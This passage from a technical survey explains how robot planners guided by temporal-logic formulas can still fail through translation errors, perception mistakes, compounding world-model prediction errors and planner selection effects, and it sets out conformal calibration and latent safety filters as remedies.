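The vote failed on 2.0% and 4.8% of the instructions. It would almost never fail if each of the 200 formulas were independently right 88% of the time, so most of the translations of some instructions must share the same error. Voting can't correct a shared error, and for an ambiguous instruction it returns the most common reading, which may not be the user's. Wu and colleagues generated these test instructions from formulas, so each had one definite meaning. Real users' instructions may be vaguer, although accuracy with voting was also about 96% on two sets of instructions written by people.

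In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 writes an STL formula for a whole manipulation task, using only propositions from a fixed library, such as "grasped" and "placed". A program splits the formula into stages and copies every "always" rule into each stage. The test had 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements, such as deadlines and areas to avoid. STeP completed 80% of them without a violation, compared with 20% for a version in which the model wrote a cost function instead of a formula, and 14% for SmolVLA, a learned policy.

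Torshizi and colleagues don't measure translation accuracy separately, so the remaining failures could come from wrong formulas or from poor execution. Another of their tests suggests that translation is a weakness. When they changed what the robot had to do, STeP succeeded on 69% and 89% of tasks in two groups but only 16% in a third. They suspect that the changes in the third group affected the goal proposition itself, for example "open" instead of "turn on".

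### From sensor readings to propositions

A correct formula still depends on a *labelling function*, which assigns to each state $s$ the set $L(s)$ of propositions true in it. The program evaluates the formula only on the sequence $L(s_0), L(s_1), \ldots$. When coordinates are known, the labelling function can compare distances.

Even with perfect measurements, somebody has to define the proposition. In the cube experiment, measured compliance depended heavily on the definition of "in the centre cell".

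A robot with a camera needs a learned labelling function. One option is a probe like those in the cube experiment, which reads a fact from a world model's latent state $z$. The developer collects latent states together with the right answers, often from a simulator, and trains only the probe. A simple probe for "in the kitchen" computes

$$P(\text{kitchen} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}},$$

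where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The proposition counts as true if the result exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. A probe can pick up a coincidence instead of the intended fact. If every kitchen in the training data has a tiled floor, a tiled bathroom may count as a kitchen.

Tests in simulation often leave out such errors. STeP reads object positions directly from the simulator and uses a camera to find objects only on the real robot, so its 80% in simulation doesn't include mistakes in recognising objects.

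Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define propositions by reference pictures instead. A pretrained vision network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. A proposition is true if the current camera image's embedding $z_t$ is close enough to that of at least one reference picture:

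$$\min_{g}\, \lVert z_t - z_g \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The standard temporal operators then combine these propositions. In one example, the rule is "always (the object is not grasped)", the threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.409, and the distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The robustness is 0.409 − 0.427 = −0.018, so the run violates the rule at the last frame, where the gripper does hold the object. Unlike a margin in metres, this number has no physical meaning, so a user can't tell whether 0.018 is a large violation.

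In tests with a simulated car, the method correctly judged whether the car was in a zone it had to avoid in 96.5% of frames. The car was outside the zone most of the time, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The method recognised 94% of the frames in which the car was in the zone, and 31% of its detections were false. On five recordings of real robot arms, it got the order of events right in four and failed on the fifth, whose stages had similar embeddings.

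### Small error rates over long runs

Suppose people step into a robot's path at 50 separate moments during a day, and the robot has to stop each time. Its detector misses a person 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misses nobody is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61,$$

so on about two days in five the robot fails to stop at least once. With a miss rate of 6%, as for the car's forbidden zone, the probability of a day without a miss falls to about 5%.

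However, the errors are probably not independent, because neighbouring camera frames are nearly identical and glare or a badly placed shelf can hide the same thing for many frames. If moments are missed or caught together in blocks of ten, the probability of no misses rises to $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$. But clustering makes a failure more likely when one detection would be enough. If errors are independent, a robot that spends five frames in a forbidden zone goes unnoticed with a probability of $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. If the same glare affects all five frames, the probability is 1%.

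The formula determines which detection errors are dangerous. Missed detections are dangerous for "always not in the nursery", while false detections are dangerous for "eventually at the charger" because a single wrong frame satisfies it. If 1% of frames produce a false detection, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false arrival in 50 frames is 39%. In "never enter the kitchen until you have been cleaned", one false detection of "cleaned" allows entry to the kitchen for the rest of the run.

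Kapoor and colleagues use *conformal prediction* to set the threshold. This method treats each run as one unit, so it doesn't assume that errors in different frames of a run are independent. For each of $n$ recorded runs, a program finds the largest distance to the reference picture among the frames where the proposition is true. It sorts these $n$ distances from smallest to largest and uses the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold. With 40 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 37th smallest. In a new run of the same kind, the detector then has at least a 90% probability of catching every true frame.

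The guarantee covers only missed detections, so it is more useful for things the plan must avoid than for goals it must reach. For one of the car's goals, the new threshold raised the share of true arrivals detected from 83% to 93%, but it also raised the share of detections that were false from 13% to 21%. The guarantee also requires the new run to resemble the recorded ones, but steering deliberately changes the runs.

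Selection adds a further problem, because a program that discards violating plans keeps the ones whose violations the detector missed. Suppose 90% of a planner's samples enter a forbidden zone, and the detector overlooks 5% of those but never raises a false alarm. The share of accepted plans that enter the zone is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1} \approx 31\%.$$

A second detector with the same miss rate would reduce this to about 2% if its errors were independent of the first one's. If both detectors learned from the same pictures, the improvement could be much smaller.

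## When the model's predictions are wrong

A robot can violate "never enter the kitchen until you have been cleaned" even when a program has checked its plan and found that it satisfies the formula. The program checks the states the model predicted, and the robot may reach different ones when it carries out the plan. This can happen even if the formula expresses exactly what the user meant and the robot reads every proposition correctly.

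### From the plan to the run

The conclusion that the run will satisfy the formula needs four statements to be true:

1. The predicted states satisfy the formula.
2. The robot carries out the actions that the program checked.
3. The real states stay close enough to the predicted ones to give the same verdict.
4. The plan is long enough to settle whether the formula holds.

Most steering methods aim at the first statement, and some come with a proof of it. The other three can still fail.

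A robot may not carry out the checked plan because its controller can't follow the path. This is one reason many satisfying plans from LTLDoG and SafeDiffuser ended in violating runs. Replanning causes another problem because the robot never carries out a whole plan. Suppose the formula is "eventually at the charger", the planner looks 20 steps ahead, and the charger is 15 steps away. A plan that waits for one step and then drives to the charger satisfies the formula. The robot waits, replans from the same spot, again looking 20 steps ahead, and may get the same plan. If this happens every time, the robot never arrives, even though every plan satisfies the formula. A deadline that counts down from the start of the run prevents this.

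Length matters for prohibitions too. A 50-step plan that satisfies "always outside the nursery" leaves step 51 open.

Accurate prediction is the hardest of these to secure. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and plain test results. Claims about prediction error come in all three kinds.

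### How large a margin is enough

Robustness turns "close enough" into a number. Let $\hat s_t$ be the predicted state at step $t$ and $s_t$ the real one, and suppose they are never more than $e$ apart. Suppose also that the score $g$ of each proposition changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the state. Then

$$|g(s_t) - g(\hat s_t)| \le L\,e \quad\text{for every } t, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad |\rho(s) - \rho(\hat s)| \le L\,e.$$

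The second inequality follows from the way robustness combines scores. "Not" flips a score's sign, which leaves the size of the error unchanged. Every other operator consists of minimums and maximums. If several numbers each change by at most $Le$, their minimum and maximum also change by at most $Le$, so nesting operators never amplifies the error. Therefore, if the plan's exact robustness is above $Le$, the real trajectory satisfies the formula.

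For a robot's distance from a wall, $L$ is 1, because moving by a metre changes the distance by at most a metre. A plan with a robustness of 10 centimetres tolerates any position error below 10 centimetres. For the distance between two robots, each of which may be off by $e$, $L$ is 2. Some rules tolerate only small errors, whatever the plan. In the can test by Zoellner and colleagues, the rule tolerates less than 5 degrees of error in the predicted tilt, even when the can is perfectly upright.

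The result compares the two trajectories step by step, so it assumes that their timing matches. A robot that drives at one metre per second along exactly the predicted path, but two seconds late, is two metres from its predicted position. The error $e$ is then at least 2, and few plans have a margin that large.

Latent states complicate this further. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes an earlier result of the same form, in which a certain kind of safety certificate on latent states carries over to the real system if it keeps a margin proportional to the model's prediction error. But an encoder can give two different real states the same latent state. If it drops the position of a block, a ball rolling towards the block and a ball rolling past it may get the same latent state. No margin measured in the latent space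 can separate them, so the certificate needs a second margin for how much safety can differ among real states that share a latent state.

### Errors that grow along the plan

A world model may be accurate for one step and useless for fifty. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so it inherits the earlier error and adds a new one. If a single prediction is off by at most $d$, and the real dynamics can multiply the gap between two nearby states by at most $\kappa$ per step, the error $e_n$ after $n$ steps obeys

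$$e_{n+1} \le \kappa\, e_n + d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n \le d\,\frac{\kappa^n - 1}{\kappa - 1}$$

when the prediction starts from the true state and $\kappa$ is not 1. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bounds are:

| Growth factor $\kappa$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

A system with a growth factor below 1 corrects itself, like a ball settling into a bowl. Small differences grow when the factor is above 1, as when a robot pushes a block off-centre and the block turns further with every push. These factors describe the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel.

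With a growth factor of 1.1 and a margin of 0.5 metres, the bound holds for 18 steps. Halving the one-step error extends this to 25 steps. A more accurate model therefore adds only a modest number of steps, which helps explain why Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors among the persistent challenges for world models.

Training the model to predict from its own earlier predictions can help. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to stay accurate over several steps. On Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target pose, their planner succeeded in 83.5% of runs with this model, compared with 24.5% with a model trained on single steps.

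Kim and colleagues point out that a mistake early in a sequence can have no visible effect until the robot touches an object again. A cup that sits slightly crooked in the gripper, for example, may cause no trouble until the robot sets it down.

### What replanning can and cannot fix

Each new observation resets the error. If the robot replans every five steps from its exact position, the bound in the last row of the table never exceeds 0.06 on the steps it executes. If it misjudges its position by 0.05 each time, the bound is about 0.14, still far below 11.6.

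The reset only helps with the executed steps, though. The program uses the rest of the plan to check whether a safe continuation exists, and those predictions are as poor as before. The next five steps may be clear but lead into a corridor that the robot can't get out of in time.

Replanning is also better at reaching goals than at obeying prohibitions. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested DINO-WM on Wall, a simulated task in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The first plan solved 54% of the problems. A second plan, starting from where the first left the agent, raised this to 88%. If the first plan had taken the agent through a forbidden area, no second plan could have undone that.

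### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

All this assumes that the model's error on the chosen plan is like its error on any other plan. The assumption fails because a planner selects plans that score well, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted robustness can choose one that violates the formula, even if the model's errors average zero. For example, it might choose among 1,000 plans that all violate the formula, each with a true robustness of −0.2. If the errors in predicted robustness are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 23 of the plans (2%) will appear to satisfy the formula. The planner will pick the best of these, which will have a predicted robustness of around +0.12 and so appear to satisfy the formula by a comfortable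 margin.

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, note that this problem doesn't depend on the kind of optimiser. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that with gradient methods, nothing keeps the optimised actions close to those in the training data, so they push the model into states it has rarely or never seen. It proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model further on them.

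Tian and colleagues searched for plans with the lowest predicted distance from the goal, using 300 candidates per round, and executed the best plan after every round. On Wall, the plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance kept falling. At round 30, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that the search had solved at some point.

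Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Keeping the actions within the range of the training data reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on a task with a cube, where the bad plans were unlucky combinations of ordinary actions. The predicted distance was barely better than chance at telling the failed plans from the good ones.

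On Wall, the cause was a mistake in the data. The agent moved twice as far in the pictures as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far each action would take it, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Correcting the positions and continuing to train the model raised success from 39% to 82%.

Tian and colleagues also found a fix that needs less computation, which is to check that the movement between two predicted states matches the actions that supposedly caused it. They trained a small network to infer the total action between consecutive predicted states, which are five actions apart in these models, and penalised plans whose actions added up to something else. The network infers only the total because many different sets of five actions lead to the same place. Success on Wall rose to 76%, and planning took at most 3% longer on the tasks they timed. The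 check brought no significant gain for planners that had rarely failed because of such mismatches, and in one such case success dropped from 67% to 52%. It seems best to measure whether a planner has this problem before adding the check.

These experiments used distance to a goal, not a temporal formula. But robustness also depends on predicted states, so a long search for high robustness should have the same problem. This is another reason to keep the guidance strength moderate and the plans close to what the planner learned.

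### Bounding the error with past runs

The margin $Le$ is only useful if we know $e$. Conformal prediction can estimate $e$ from recorded runs, the same way Kapoor and colleagues used it to set a detector's threshold.

Suppose a robot has completed 99 calibration runs. For each run, a program records the largest gap between predicted and real states. The 95th smallest of these 99 gaps is, say, 0.3 metres. If the next run is of the same kind as the others, its largest gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among all 100 gaps. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is at most 0.3 metres. A plan with a robustness above $0.3L$ should therefore succeed at least 95% of the time.

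The 100 runs must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. A 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration runs, and the 95% is an average over possible sets of those runs. With 99 calibration runs, the probability that the bound holds is between about 91% and 98% for nine in ten sets.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) apply this to reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*. Their method enlarges every obstacle by the conformal bound, shrinks the goal region by the same amount, and gives the stricter problem to any planner. They prove that a plan solving this stricter problem in the model also works on the real robot with the chosen probability.

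Their error measure accounts for the planner's tendency to pick plans that look better than they are because of model errors. For each calibration problem, it takes the worst gap over all plans that solve the problem in the model, so the bound holds whichever plan the planner picks. It is impossible to execute all those plans, so in practice they try a limited number, and a strong optimiser might find a plan with a worse gap that they missed.

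The probability is also an average over a mixture of problems, so it can be lower for some of them. If half the problems are easy and plans for them always succeed, plans for the other half could succeed only 90% of the time and the total would still be 95%.

*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the nearest result for STL. A robot has to satisfy an STL formula among people or vehicles that it does not control. Conformal prediction gives regions around these agents' predicted paths that are valid for all agents and all steps at once. An optimiser then finds controls that satisfy the formula wherever the agents are within those regions. The guarantee covers errors in predicting how the other agents move, but it requires the robot's own motion to follow a known model, which a learned world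 model doesn't provide.

*Pixels to Proofs* handles errors in a learned world model. Its method, SLS², bounds the error of a single prediction and uses that bound to compute a tube, the set of all latent states the robot could be in at each step. The safety rule must hold throughout the tube. To limit the total risk to $\delta$ over $T$ steps, SLS² allows each step a risk of $\delta/T$. For example, a total risk of 5% over ten steps allows 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions.

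In one test, a simulated arm had to keep its gripper below 9 centimetres while carrying a cube, and in another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that obeyed the rule, then the share that both obeyed it and reached the goal.

| Planner | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |
| Safety rule without error margins | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
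| SLS² | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |

The planner in the middle row also replans and uses the same world model, so replanning alone did not make up for the missing margins. Each entry is based on only about 35 runs. The rules are simple "always" rules, and a formula with "until" would also need a tube that tracks progress.

### When steering invalidates the bound

Calibration runs from an unguided planner are of little use for judging a guided one, because the model may be much less accurate in the places where guidance sends the robot. If the 99 runs went straight through the hall and a new formula sends the robot around by the cellar stairs, the 0.3-metre figure no longer applies.

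Selection can cause the same problem without changing any plan, just as it concentrates the violations that a detector misses. Suppose 5% of all plans have errors above the bound and only 10% pass the margin test. In the worst case, every plan with a large error passes, so half of the accepted plans are unsafe.

The natural answer is to calibrate with guidance and selection switched on. This leads in a circle, because the margin affects the plans, the plans affect the errors, and the errors determine the margin. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, break the circle with a limit on how much the errors can change. If the current bound is $q$ and the new margin can raise the error of any run by at most $M$, then

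$$q_{\text{new}} = q + M$$

is a valid bound for the new behaviour. With a bound of 0.30 and a possible increase of 0.05, the robot needs a margin of 0.35. It collects fresh runs with that margin and repeats the process. Cherenson and Panagou demonstrate this with teams of robots that carry a load, keep a formation or track a target.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same correction when other agents react to the robot, with $M$ proportional to the size of the policy change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses it for feedback controllers. All three methods require knowing how sensitive the errors are to a change in behaviour. For a large neural network, any provable limit on this sensitivity may be so loose that no plan has enough margin.

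Steering with formulas makes this harder because its main appeal is that users can supply a new formula at any time. One could calibrate on formulas drawn at random from the same mix that users will request. The guarantee would then average over formulas, and an unusual one could fall far below 95%. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses a mismatch between calibration and use, but it does so for classifying recorded trajectories with learned STL formulas, so it doesn't account for the planner's influence on its own data.

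### Filters that check each action

A *latent safety filter* takes a different approach. It leaves the plan alone and checks each action just before the robot executes it. If the world model predicts that the action leads somewhere unsafe, a fallback policy takes over. The check relies on a value function $V$ for latent states $z$:

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\, l(z),\ \max_a V(z') \,\big\},$$

where $l(z)$ is negative if the state is already a failure and $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. This is the highest robustness that any behaviour could achieve for "always safe" from that state on, if the model is right. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, so the filter catches dead ends that a one-step check would miss.

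*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose model was trained on data with no entries into one of two danger zones. When the model predicted a path into that zone, the car reappeared somewhere safe in the prediction. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive into the zone.

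The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure state to be avoided. In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The failure rate over 1,000 starts was 41% without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with UNISafe. The share of runs that ended with neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%.

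UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, which limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar. This guarantee does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar and dangerous situation, because nobody has examples of those to calibrate on. Seo and colleagues say that their assurance covers only this component, not the whole system.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the action by the worst latent state within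 that radius.

The radius adjusts itself through a target miss rate $\alpha_t$, where a lower rate means a larger radius:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t).$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last error fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss, whatever the sequence of errors, so this part does not require the errors to be exchangeable.

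The tradeoff is a weak guarantee. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, and their theorem accounts for the cap and for the time the adjustment takes. With their simulation settings, it guarantees with 95% probability that no more than about 47% of the errors in a 100-step run fall outside the radius. Even a much smaller share could include the error at the one step that matters. The cap does rely on exchangeability, which the filter can violate if the calibration runs contain no recoveries.

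The filter still did well in tests. In one, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin using delayed camera images. When Cao and Bansal replayed failed runs, their filter rescued twice as many as the best competing filter. In simulation with a mismatched model, UNISafe had fewer failures than their filter but often stalled. Comparing predictions with observations can reveal an error only after it has happened, so their filter helps most when errors build up over several steps.

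Any such filter also refuses some safe actions. Mootz and colleagues reverse UNISafe's approach by calibrating their filter on known unsafe actions, so that it accepts a new unsafe action with at most a chosen probability. How many safe actions it refuses depends on how well the latent states separate safe situations from unsafe ones. If they don't distinguish 95 safe situations from 5 unsafe ones, the filter can refuse the 5 only by refusing all 100. In a visual navigation task, they compared three ways of using safety labels at the same level of risk. With a separate encoder trained only on those labels, the filter refused the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals.

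### Rules with no end date

The guarantees so far cover runs of limited length. For rules that apply forever, even a tiny error can change everything. Suppose a robot has a 0.001 chance of entering the nursery at each step, independently of the other steps, while its model puts the chance at zero:

| Length of the run | "Always outside" in the model | "Always outside" in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.90 |
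| 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.37 |
| Forever | 1 | 0 |

Over 100 steps, a small error in the model causes a small error in the computed probability of satisfying the specification. Over an infinite run, any fixed chance of failure per step, however small, changes that probability from 1 to 0. Data cannot rule out a small enough chance of failure. For example, a robot that fails with probability 0.001 per step still has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without a failure.

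Yang and colleagues (2021) proved which LTL objectives reinforcement learning can learn with a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. "Safe for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually at the goal" and "always safe" do not.

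The proof uses two environments that look the same at first. The agent is in a room with two buttons and must eventually reach a goal. In the first environment, pressing the left button takes the agent to the goal with probability $p$, and pressing the right button takes it to a trap with probability $p$. Otherwise, nothing happens. The second environment swaps the buttons' effects. In both environments, the best policy keeps pressing the button that can lead to the goal and reaches it with certainty, while repeatedly pressing the other button eventually leads to the trap.

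Until a button has done something, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, and no method can beat a coin toss in both. After $N$ presses, the chance that nothing has happened is $(1-p)^N$. Half of this has to be at most $\delta$, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, the agent needs about 160 presses if $p$ is 0.01 and about 16,000 if $p$ is 0.0001. Since it does not know $p$, no number of presses is enough for every case. Yang and colleagues relabel the states of similar environments to extend the argument to all other formulas whose truth cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. When they ran existing algorithms on such environments, the number of samples needed rose as $p$ fell.

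A fixed horizon removes the difficulty because rare events hardly matter within it. If the agent has only 100 steps and $p$ is 0.0001, pressing the correct button reaches the goal just 1% of the time. Pressing the wrong button therefore gives a success probability within 0.01 of the best policy's, so a tolerance of 0.05 accepts either button.

Under the theorem, plans of a fixed length and STL formulas whose time windows all end are learnable in principle from finite data. A particular diffusion planner or world model may still not have learned enough.

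Extra knowledge about the environment can restore guarantees for infinite runs. If the agent knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, the 160 presses in the example are enough. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an algorithm whose guarantee depends on a mixing time, roughly how long the best policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a related quantity, the "ε-recurrence time", which measures how quickly a policy approaches satisfaction in the limit. Both quantities are usually unknown for a household robot.

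Another option is to change the objective so that the distant future counts less. Suppose the run has a 1% chance of ending after each step, and the rule has to hold only until the run ends. With a failure chance of 0.001 per step, the robot keeps the rule with a probability of about 0.91, which rises smoothly towards 1 as the failure chance falls. Yang and colleagues conjecture that certain relaxed objectives of this general kind are learnable. But discounting changes what the rule means. The run lasts beyond step 1,000 only about once in 23,000 times, so a failure after that point has almost no effect on the objective.

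A requirement over a fixed period, such as "stay outside the nursery for the next eight hours", applies in full until the period ends, but it is still hard to meet. If the robot makes one decision per second, a 99% chance of success requires a failure probability below about one in 2.9 million per decision. Showing that 99% success rate with 95% confidence from test runs alone would take about 300 eight-hour runs without a failure.
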